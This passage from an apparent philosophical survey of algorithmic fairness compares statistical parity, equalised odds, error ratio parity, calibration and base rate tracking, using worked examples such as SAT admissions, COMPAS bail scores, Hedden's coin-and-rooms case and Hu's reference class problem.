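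|---|---|---|---|
| A real difference in ability | 1500 | 15% | Unfair to group B |
| Distortion by the test | 1400 | 30% | Fair |
| 40 points real, 60 points distortion | 1440 | 23% | An overcorrection |

The first row follows from "what you see is what you get". To equalise the rates, the college would have to admit people from group A who scored 1400 and refuse people from group B who scored 1450 and are more able. The second row follows from "we're all equal". A score of 1400 in group A then shows the same ability as 1500 in group B, so a single cut-off turns away able people from group A.

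In the third row neither assumption holds. Friedler and colleagues describe a case where the groups really differ and the measurements exaggerate the difference. Equal rates then discriminate against the abler group, while taking the scores at face value discriminates against the other. Doubts about a test are therefore not enough to justify parity. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African-American students. This is evidence of distortion, but it does not establish that there would be no gap on a better test. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, adds that the under-represented group may be better qualified, in which case equal rates would give it too little.

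Friedler and colleagues also prove that parity guarantees non-discrimination if "we're all equal" is true. By non-discrimination they mean that the whole process, from true qualities to decisions, does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. The proof is short and relies almost entirely on the assumption, because groups that start equal and end equal cannot have moved far apart.

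Which assumption is right depends partly on what the college wants to reward. If it wants to reward present achievement, the SAT may measure that well. If it wants to reward the potential that applicants had at birth, the same scores may be badly distorted, because schooling has affected them. A college might also want to act as a social equaliser and admit people from different classes at similar rates. Its policy would then treat the groups as equal, whether or not they are.

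Binns considers a college that treats a score of 1500 from a disadvantaged group as equal to 1600 from the other group, because it has concluded that adversity lowers the disadvantaged group's scores by 100 points. A rejected applicant from the other group might point to raw scores and complain that the college refused a better candidate. For Binns, this applicant is disputing the college's conclusion about what caused the gap, and not whether fairness is owed to individuals or to groups.

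A weaker criterion, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who share some characteristic R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, G = b)

Whether this is a compromise depends on R. If R is the SAT score, the single cut-off of 1500 satisfies the criterion, and the college again admits 15 per cent of group A. Choosing R means deciding which measurements to take at face value.

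### Inequality before the test

Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" both for the belief that groups have the same abilities and for the policy of treating them as if they did, because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two by adding a "potential space" for the potential people are born with. They use "life's bias" for whatever leads groups with the same potential to develop different abilities. Measurement bias arises later, when a test or record makes the groups' abilities look more different than they are.

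In an example from Binns, a bank's records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. One cause might be that clerks let men pay late without marking it against them, which is measurement bias. Another might be that more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. This is life's bias, and it means that the women really are less likely to repay. Taken literally, "we're all equal" supports parity only if measurement bias explains the whole gap.

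Hertweck and colleagues then suggest responsibility as a moral reason that covers both causes, since the women chose neither the clerks' leniency nor the social structures that leave more of them raising children alone. This leads to a broader rule, that parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

Whether a difference between groups is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. If parents in one culture read to their children more often, the children may score higher on tests. Some philosophers think that such an advantage is never unjust, while luck egalitarians object to it because the children did not choose their parents. Two banks with the same data could therefore disagree about statistical parity because they disagree about whether this kind of advantage is unjust.

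Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule, using two invented cases. In one, a severe congenital disorder is equally likely in two groups, except that air pollution during pregnancy raises the risk. Discrimination has kept one of the groups, the green group, poor, so more of its members live near chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines, and a test predicts perfectly which children need it.

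Suppose the test identifies 30 in every 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 in every 1,000 orange ones. The groups have equal potential and the cause of the gap is plainly unjust, so the rule calls for equal treatment rates. But to equalise the rates, doctors would have to withhold the cure from 20 green children, treat 20 healthy orange children and give them migraines, or do some of each. This would make some children worse off and none better off. When doctors follow the accurate test, no other decision would have been better for any child, so nobody has a complaint against the test. The injustice is in the poverty and the pollution, which parity would not remedy.

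This example refutes the rule as a universal claim, but it is weaker evidence against applying the rule to jobs and loans. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate the objection that the medical treatment in their example does not benefit everyone, and reply that a place at too demanding a university may not benefit everyone either. But most rejected applicants want the place, whereas no healthy child needs the treatment. When people compete for something they all want, those who lose out because of an earlier injustice may have a complaint that the children in the example do not have.

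The other case involves drones that rescue people from a flood. A drone sent to the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, is more likely to save someone than one sent to the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. Maximising the number of rescues gives orange people perhaps ten times the chance of survival. Nobody wronged the green group, whose members preferred to live near one another. But everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances, to be balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit this example is less robust than the other. One must also decide what to equalise. Sending drones at equal rates would not give people equal chances of rescue, because drones succeed less often in the suburbs.

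### The perfect predictor

The standard objection to statistical parity is that a perfect predictor is fair but violates parity when base rates differ between groups, so fairness does not require parity.

The first premise is true because a perfect predictor flags exactly the people who have the trait, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. But such a predictor is perfect only at predicting the recorded outcome. If managers underrate women's work, a system that predicts their ratings without error will underrate women too. The objection therefore holds only if the outcome was recorded accurately.

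The second premise is more doubtful. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* supports it by arguing that a perfect algorithm would presumably not be unfair merely because base rates differ between groups. But Hedden is discussing predictions, and notes that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Defenders of parity usually care about who gets the job or the loan. They can accept that a prediction is fair and still deny that an employer or lender may simply act on it.

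Their reason is that an accurate forecast of an unjust situation can help prolong it. *Relative notions of fairness* calls this compounding injustice: people receive a worse decision because of a wrong they have already suffered. Binns gives the example of students who are less likely to graduate because of racism or sexism at the college itself. If a perfect predictor foresaw that they would not graduate, the college would turn them away because of its own mistreatment of them, so the second premise is false in that case.

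But in the case of the congenital disorder, acting on a perfect prediction is fair even though injustice caused the difference in base rates. This one case is enough to show that parity is not always necessary for fairness, but it does not show that a particular college or employer may ignore unequal rates. Hedden also allows that violating a criterion such as parity may be some evidence of unfairness.

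The reply about compounding injustice gives a college a reason to discount only the part of a gap that injustice caused, so it supports equal rates only if injustice caused the whole gap. *Relative notions of fairness* warns that such discounting, taken to its logical conclusion, could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. Discounting also places the burden of correction on the decision-maker, at least initially, whereas taxpayers would pay for better schools. Lending simulations by Liu and colleagues also showed that equal selection rates today do not always produce equality later.

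### Careless selection within one group

Even people who want equal selection rates would reject some ways of achieving them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes a rule that accepts 80 per cent of women by drawing a random number from 1 to 10 for each woman and rejecting those who get 9 or 10. If the decision-maker accepts 80 per cent of men after careful assessment, the result satisfies parity.

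A decision that satisfies statistical parity can still harm a group later. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a firm hires 40 of each, choosing the men carefully and the women by lot. All 40 men will be qualified, but only about 20 of the women. In the firm's records, women will then appear worse at the job, although the two groups of applicants were equally qualified. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warns that a firm could bring it about on purpose. It also reports that some firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. Friedler and colleagues answer that checking the final hires would expose this practice, but it would do so only if the firm rejected the weak candidates it interviewed.

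A model may select poorly within a group even if no one intends it to. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen simply because the model has little training data about that group. Auditors can easily miss the problem because they can confirm parity without checking whether the people selected were qualified.

The usual remedy is to add a second requirement. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) seeks the most useful predictions that satisfy parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* proposes equal rates between groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group. In the SAT example, the college would admit the top 30 per cent of each group. Careless selection therefore shows that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but not that it is unnecessary. However, the remedy assumes that the data can rank people within a group. Someone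 who favours parity because they distrust the test must believe that the test distorts comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them.

An advertiser could show a loan offer to equal shares of two groups, but choose people who want a loan in one group and people who do not in the other. Ranking people well within each group would avoid this problem, but equal exposure still would not guarantee equal benefit. *Relative notions of fairness* observes that targeted advertising may tell wealthy people about things they can afford while drawing poorer people into payday loans.

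## What do equal error rates assume about desert and care?

Equal opportunity and equalised odds, unlike statistical parity, compare only people with the same true outcome. Both are based on the idea that people who behave alike should run the same risk of a wrong decision, whatever group they belong to.

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the two criteria, also gave a practical argument for them. When a lender knows little about a group, the creditworthy members of that group usually bear the consequences. Equalised odds doesn't allow the lender to predict accurately for the majority alone, so poor information about any group reduces the lender's own profits. The cost of uncertainty then falls on the lender, which is the party that can collect better data.

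### Deserving an A

Loi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between criteria with an algorithm that grades student papers, a case adapted from Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). Each of the 606 papers objectively deserves an A or a B.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 | 201 |
| Of these, papers that get an A | 2 (2%) | 200 (99.5%) |
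| Papers that deserve a B | 201 | 102 |
| Of these, papers that get an A | 1 (0.5%) | 100 (98%) |
| Share of A grades that are correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of B grades that are correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The algorithm's grades are equally reliable for both religions, but a Buddhist who wrote an A paper has almost no chance of getting an A. If the quality of the paper justifies the grade, two students who wrote A papers have the same claim to an A, yet the algorithm satisfies that claim only for Muslims. In this extreme example, someone who gave every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A without reading a page would be right about 402 papers, and the algorithm is right about 404. Grades can therefore be equally reliable for both groups and still come very close to stereotyping, which we can see by comparing error rates.

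This argument is harder to apply to bail, because the conduct that is supposed to ground the claim has not happened yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a score that means seven in ten people will reoffend may be accurate even though a particular person with that score does not. Suppose two defendants each have an even chance of reoffending, and only one does. Equalised odds assigns them to different comparison classes, although nothing distinguished them on the day of the hearing. We can say that the defendant who did not reoffend deserved release all along only if later conduct can determine what someone deserved at the hearing.

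### Weighing two kinds of mistake

A different defence looks at the decision-maker's priorities. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a criterion called error ratio parity, which requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (FNR) to be the same in each group:

FPR(a) / FNR(a) = FPR(b) / FNR(b)

Airport screeners search many harmless travellers because missing one terrorist could be deadly. Criminal courts are more concerned with avoiding wrongful convictions, and the jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. How an institution balances the two errors reflects a judgement about which is worse. If juries convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, everyone would recognise the unequal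 treatment. Hellman argues that applying a different error ratio to each race is wrong in the same way. For COMPAS, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though courts worried about needless detention mainly when the defendant was white.

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, develop the thought into a general theory, on which fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups and not on the outcomes those groups receive. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us goodwill. A decision-maker's concern shows in the threshold. Suppose a needless detention is c times as bad as a missed reoffender, and correct decisions cost nothing. Detaining someone with risk p then has an expected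 cost of c(1 − p), and releasing them has an expected cost of p, so detention is the better choice only if

p > c/(c + 1)

If a judge considers wrongly jailing a defendant c times as bad as wrongly releasing one, the risk threshold for jail is 50 per cent when c = 1, 60 per cent when c = 1.5, and 91 per cent when c is Blackstone's ten. A judge who uses c = 1.5 for white defendants and c = 1 for Black defendants will jail a Black defendant whose risk is 55 per cent and release a white defendant with the same risk. The Black defendant has reason to resent this. According to the encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal concern for the groups.

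Scholars also disagree about whose interests belong in the comparison. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would count every member of a minority group whom the tool affects, including potential victims of crime, who often belong to the same group as the offender. Hellman compares only the people whom the algorithm scores, because a benefit to a defendant's neighbours does not show that the court treated the defendant fairly.

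### One threshold, unequal error rates

Long agrees that applying different thresholds without justification is unfair but denies that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, although they can be a symptom of unfairness elsewhere. When groups have different base rates, their error rates can differ even if a court applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose a court knows each defendant's risk exactly and detains anyone whose risk is at least 60 per cent.

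| Risk of reoffending | Decision | Group A: all defendants | Group A: would not reoffend | Group B: all defendants | Group B: would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Release | 400 | 300 | 640 | 480 |
| 50% | Release | 200 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 75% | Detain | 400 | 100 | 240 | 60 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |

The false positive rate is 100/500, or 20 per cent, in group A and 60/600, or 10 per cent, in group B. The false negative rates are 40 and 55 per cent. Hellman's ratio is therefore 0.50 in group A and 0.18 in group B, although the court weighed the two mistakes the same way for everyone.

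This is the problem of infra-marginality. Only people close to the threshold (those at the margin) show how strict the court is. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Group A has more people well above the threshold, and some of them would not have reoffended.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by lowering group B's threshold to 50 per cent. This would detain another 120 people from group B, half of whom would not have reoffended, and raise the group's rate to 120/600, or 20 per cent. Of two defendants with a 50 per cent risk, the court would release the one from group A and detain the one from group B. Alternatively, the court could release half of group A's high-risk defendants at random. That would cut group A's rate to 10 per cent, but 150 of the 200 people released would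 reoffend. A defendant with a 75 per cent risk would have a 50 per cent chance of release in group A and no chance in group B.

Long allows group-specific thresholds when the same mistake harms one group more, and thinks this may well be true of jailing Black defendants. A high false positive rate can contribute to such harm, since a neighbourhood that loses many people to needless detention may suffer more from each further loss. But the size of the harm then justifies the adjustment, and the right adjustment may not make the groups' false positive rates equal.

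Hellman accepts much of this. Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom there is similar evidence. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, far more than ten should go free for each one convicted. Unequal ratios are therefore a warning, not proof of unfairness. They give a court reason to spend money on checking its data, since arrests may reflect policing as well as crime. They also give it reason to ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice, as a parole board might if it held a prisoner longer because childhood abuse had made them more likely to reoffend. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, takes a similar view of fairness criteria in general, arguing that it is a mistake to treat them as necessary or sufficient conditions.

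The position is easier to defend if it treats unequal ratios only as evidence of unequal care, but this weakens the link between the two. The impartial court in the table also produces unequal ratios, so where base rates differ, the ratio is weak evidence of how much anyone cares. Comparing the thresholds directly would be a better test.

### Who has a complaint?

Long's original grading case is meant to show that error rates do not matter even to the people they disadvantage. A teacher marks two sections of a course with the same rubric, and 80 per cent of the Bs in each section are correct.

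| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students who wrote A papers were four times as likely to suffer this mistake in section 2 as in section 1. Long replies that the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long argues that people who have no reason to prefer being in another group have no complaint of unfairness based on the difference between the groups. If nobody has such a complaint, unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair.

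The argument is persuasive about Filbert, who could have carried the same paper into the other classroom. But if every A paper had the same risk of getting a B, the false positive rates in the two sections would match. Since they differ under one rubric, the A papers in section 2 must, on the whole, look more like B papers. That difference is due to chance between sections of a course, but between races or social classes it often has a cause. A Black defendant who had been white might have lived on a different street and had fewer arrests on file, so we can't assume the "paper" would be the same. The premise that nobody has a reason to prefer the other group holds only if we change a person's race and keep fixed everything that race has affected.

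Grant's defence of equalised odds begins with people in this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and default, so a poor person who will do neither has trouble showing that she is an exception. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The remedy is a version of equalised odds based on individual chances, which requires that people who are in fact equally qualified have the same chance of being classified correctly, whichever group they come from. In the bail example, one in five of the harmless people in group A looks dangerous on paper, compared with one in ten in group B.

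Long would answer that the court could not tell these people apart from others with a 75 per cent risk, and treated them all alike. To explain why equal rates nonetheless seem fair, Long imagines a caving trip for people under six feet tall. The organisers know that 50 men and 100 women qualify but must leave 30 of them behind, so they should give each person the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. Equal rates are the right standard there because the organisers know who qualifies, whereas a court does not know who will reoffend.

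Long and Grant disagree mainly because Long judges the court by what it knew, while Grant judges it partly by facts it could not know. I don't think either standard is enough for every purpose.

 

Long's account is the better guide to whether a judge did wrong, since a judge can act only on the evidence. Grant's account explains why the harmless defendant still has a grievance, which may be against whoever made that evidence misleading or declined to look for better evidence.

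### Better evidence instead of different thresholds

According to the encyclopedia's summary of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They regard this as a fault in the predictions themselves, whatever anyone later does with them. On their view, worse performance for a group matters when it results from systematic injustice, but need not matter between two arbitrary groups such as Filbert's sections.

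This avoids much of Long's objection, because better evidence can narrow a gap in false positive rates without different thresholds. Suppose the court investigates group A's 400 high-risk defendants more closely and finds that 100 of them have only a 50 per cent risk of reoffending, while the other 300 have a risk of about 83 per cent. Under the same 60 per cent threshold, it releases the 100, 50 of whom would not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls to 50/500, or 10 per cent, which matches group B's. Long writes that demanding equal false positive rates necessarily means demanding different thresholds, but that is true only if the evidence stays the same.

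Hellman also favours greater accuracy, and suggests letting an algorithm use race to determine which other facts it relies on. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the algorithm can ignore housing when assessing Black defendants. Hellman argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many designers assume.

Better evidence will not always make error rates equal, and Lazar and Stone's criterion does not require them to be equal. It leaves open how large a loss to the advantaged group is unreasonable. Whether a model meets the criterion also depends on how performance is measured. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was right about 64 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants, a much smaller gap than the gap in their false positive rates.

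### Detention or help

Now suppose that a flag in the bail example leads to housing support and drug treatment instead of jail. The predictions and error rates stay the same. Group A's higher false positive rate now means that more of its members receive help they did not need, which does them little harm. The serious mistake is now the false negative, which is more common in group B, where 55 per cent of future reoffenders miss out on help, compared with 40 per cent in group A.

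Equalising the false positive rates could leave group A worse off. If the agency did so by drawing lots among that group's 400 high-risk people, 200 of them would lose their support, while people in group B with the same risk would keep theirs. Long makes this point with the example of a cash payment to defendants at high risk of rearrest, where equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants. According to Long, the criterion seemed right for COMPAS because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one, and being flagged was harmful.

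A defender of equal error rates can reply that we should equalise the rate that tracks the harm, which for a support programme is the false negative rate. This resolves the cash payment case, but not the case of two defendants of equal risk whom a court treats differently. It also means that a vendor cannot certify a tool's error rates as fair without knowing what its customers will do to the people it flags. The legal scholar Mayson instead urges criminal courts to change how they use risk predictions, responding with support rather than restraint wherever they can.

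### Hiring committees and juries

In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) asks whether our views about fair algorithms should change our views about fair human decisions, using hiring as the test case.

In an example from *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. For each sex, a hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones.

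| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified but approved | 32 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 32/320 = 10% | 48/480 = 10% |
| Share of those approved who are qualified | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

The committee satisfies equalised odds, but its approval is far better evidence of a man's ability than of a woman's. Researchers who test for discrimination by sending employers identical applications under male and female names would find no bias here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would agree. If so, we cannot also hold that a sentencing tool is unfair whenever its scores mean different things for different races, unless hiring and sentencing differ in some relevant way. Lippert-Rasmussen considers and rejects several possible differences, including the involvement of a machine, the difference between harm and benefit, and the role of the state.

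Long's argument about Filbert can be turned around. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected might complain that more of the approved women were unqualified. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of approval would still have been 10 per cent, so he has no reason to prefer the other group either. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither equal error rates nor equally meaningful scores are necessary for fairness, but allows that equalising error rates might sometimes promote fairness.

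The example supports equal error rates less than it may seem to. Identical applications under different names test whether the committee treats the same evidence the same way. A committee could pass that test and still have unequal error rates if qualified women's applications looked weaker than those of equally qualified men. The test therefore favours neither criterion over the other.

Criminal trials raise the same question more sharply. Hellman cites Di Bello and O'Neil, who hold that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Suppose innocent people from one group more often have incriminating evidence against them because they live closer to where crimes occur. If courts equalised wrongful convictions by adjusting the threshold for conviction, juries would have to demand stronger proof against that group, and so acquit one defendant and convict another on equally strong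 evidence. Few people would accept that. Courts could instead change what the jury hears, as many already do when they restrict evidence of a defendant's earlier convictions. This could reduce the risk to innocent people while keeping one standard of proof for everyone.

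## Does calibration express fairness, or only accuracy?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that the risk indicated by a score can depend on the defendant's sex. In Broward County, less than half of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A judge who detained everyone with a seven and released everyone with a six would therefore have jailed some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

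Calibration between women and men would prevent this. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* explains its appeal by the idea that a score should carry the same evidential weight whoever receives it. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* also holds that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group. Without calibration, the people who use a score may correct it themselves. Some judges already discount women's scores in their heads, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for each sex.

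Calibration requires that people with the same score turn out positive at the same rate in every group, and that this rate equal the score. Hedden suggests that fairness may require only the first, and that the second is a matter of accuracy. But the first requirement alone permits absurd tools. If a court gave each defendant a score of one minus their true risk, people with a score of 0.9 would reoffend 10 per cent of the time in every group. The scores would mean the same thing for everyone, but they would rank the safest defendants as the most dangerous.

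### Coins and rooms

Hedden reaches calibration by elimination. The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate every standard criterion except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of the others.

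In the example, everyone receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other statistics all differ:

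| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 = 87.5% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
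| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is a proposed criterion, including equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity. The algorithm violates all ten because the coins in room A have chances of heads further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. It satisfies calibration because a coin labelled 0.75 has the same chance of landing heads in either room. This fair algorithm fails nearly all the criteria even though the base rates in the two rooms are equal. The impossibility theorems do not rule out meeting all the criteria when base rates are equal, so they do not explain this failure.

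The example gives no positive reason to accept calibration, as Hedden acknowledges. That reason has to come from the idea of equal evidential weight. Calibration can also conflict with the rule that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The algorithm can then calibrate its scores within each room only by using the room as a predictor. Hedden would rather give up the rule than give up calibration.

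### Can a room stand in for a race?

Unlike social groups, rooms have no history of oppression, and being in one does not affect how a coin lands. Hedden accepts these differences but replies that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The example also works if an unjust society gave the people in the rooms some of their traits, since the algorithm does not wrong anyone because of their room as long as chance decides who goes where.

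This reply refutes the view that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups. It does not apply to the narrower claim that fairness requires them between races, or between other groups whose disadvantage has shaped the evidence about them. Lazar and Stone, for example, object to unequal accuracy only in cases with a background of injustice.

Di Bello and Gong, quoted in Stewart's *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), object that although an algorithm whose scores track the objective risks may seem fair whatever its error rates, the same error rates may be unfair when the scores do not track those risks. This objection is good because defendants differ from the people in room B. The label on a coin is the best possible evidence, so nobody in room B can complain that the predictor should have looked for more. A defendant often can make that complaint, and unequal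 error rates may be the first sign that it is justified.

Hedden argues that one could attach payoffs to the predictions in the coin example without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that the algorithm seems fair only because nothing depends on it. Beliefs can also wrong people before anyone acts on them. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club assumed that the Black historian John Hope Franklin was a member of staff, and her assumption seems objectionable regardless of what she did next.

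On this view, if a fair prediction has bad effects, it may be better to change something other than the prediction. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more heavily. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge simple and cut their income tax. A court could likewise keep a calibrated score and change its bail policy. Hedden admits that this approach often fails, because the company that builds a tool cannot rewrite bail law, and the people who can may refuse.

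*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar 2020) shows when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates under a single threshold for everyone. Its method removed the error disparities in COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. However, the conflict between criteria reappears in the decisions based on those scores. By Chouldechova's equation, if error rates are equal and base rates are not, a flag must be right more often in one group than in the other. A judge would therefore need to see the scores, not just the flags, to have evidence that means the same for both races.

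### What does Emily's score mean?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions whether calibration delivers equal evidential weight at all. Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and a tool has given her a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80 per cent risk. In Hu's example, the tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex:

| People with a score of 8 who are | Share who turn out positive |
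|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| White and 20 years old | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and 20 years old | 70% |

Emily belongs to all five groups, and the table contains three different estimates of her risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is unclear which rate applies. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's 8 only if her racial group is the right one to put her in. For the score to mean the same for everyone, the tool would have to be calibrated for the right group in every case, and nobody who makes the claim has shown that it is.

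Checking calibration in more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. For example, people who score 0.8 and do not reoffend form a group whose reoffending rate is zero, so the score is not calibrated for them. The same construction works for any score between 0 and 1. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across a population, although they cannot settle the probability for one individual. Hu accepts that such methods improve predictions but denies that this makes any two people's scores mean the same thing.

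A defender of calibration could claim only that scores mean the same for women and men on average. Hu finds little reassurance in this, since the tool scores individuals and there is no such thing as a "woman score". Hedden makes an intermediate claim, that a miscalibrated tool treats individuals differently because of their group. Hu objects that a statistic cannot establish this. A model that combines many facts about Emily does not treat her as a woman rather than as a white person or a 20-year-old, and the table does not show why her score is too high.

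The hiring committee example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* supports Hu on this point. The committee treated male and female applicants alike, but its approval was much better evidence of ability for men than for women.

Hu allows that calibration may still help to diagnose other kinds of unfairness. If a court discovers that a score of seven means a different risk for women than for men, it has found an error it can correct. But the court chose to compare the sexes rather than people born on odd and even dates. The reason for that choice is moral or historical and cannot be found in a calibration table.

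### A lender that ignores information

A tool can be calibrated for the groups that matter and still be plainly unfair. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In both, half the applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.1 chance. The lender studies each applicant in group A carefully, but ignores the same information about group B and gives everyone in it the group average score of 0.5. It lends to anyone with a score of at least 0.6.

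| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 people at 0.9, 50 at 0.1 | 100 people at 0.5 |
| Share who would repay at each score | 90% and 10% | 50% |
| Loans | 50 | 0 |
| Share of good borrowers who get a loan | 45/50 = 90% | 0/50 = 0% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and everyone faces the same threshold. But group B gets no loans, although its members are exactly as creditworthy as those of group A. This problem shows up as a violation of both equal opportunity and statistical parity.

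*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) connects this method with redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. It also describes the reverse, where the method favours a group. If 20 per cent of white defendants reoffend and a court labels all white defendants average risk, the label is calibrated. With a detention threshold above 20 per cent, the court would release even the most dangerous white defendants while still detaining high-risk Black defendants. The paper found no evidence that organisations had deliberately left out information when building such scores, but a lender with few records about a group could produce similarly uninformative scores unintentionally.

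The example shows that calibration is only one part of accuracy. The lender's score of 0.5 is calibrated, because half the people who receive it will repay, but it doesn't separate good risks from bad. A tool can therefore be calibrated for two groups and much more informative about one of them. To detect this, an auditor has to check what information was available and whether the lender used it. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and he expects any further requirements to concern an algorithm's inner workings.

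Ordinary training for accuracy tends to produce calibration as well. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove this for many settings in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*. They add that a model violates statistical parity and equalised odds more strongly as it approaches the best possible predictions. A company that announces its tool is calibrated may therefore have shown only that its training worked.

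### Base rate tracking and the ideal of perfection

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different criterion, called base rate tracking. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, starts from the idea that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. Let E(S | G = a) be the average score in group a, and p(a) its base rate. The criterion is

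E(S | G = a) − p(a) = E(S | G = b) − p(b)

If one group's base rate is ten points higher, its average score must be ten points higher too. A smaller gap would be as unfair as a larger one. For example, it would be wrong to predict that women will reoffend as often as men if they reoffend much less often.

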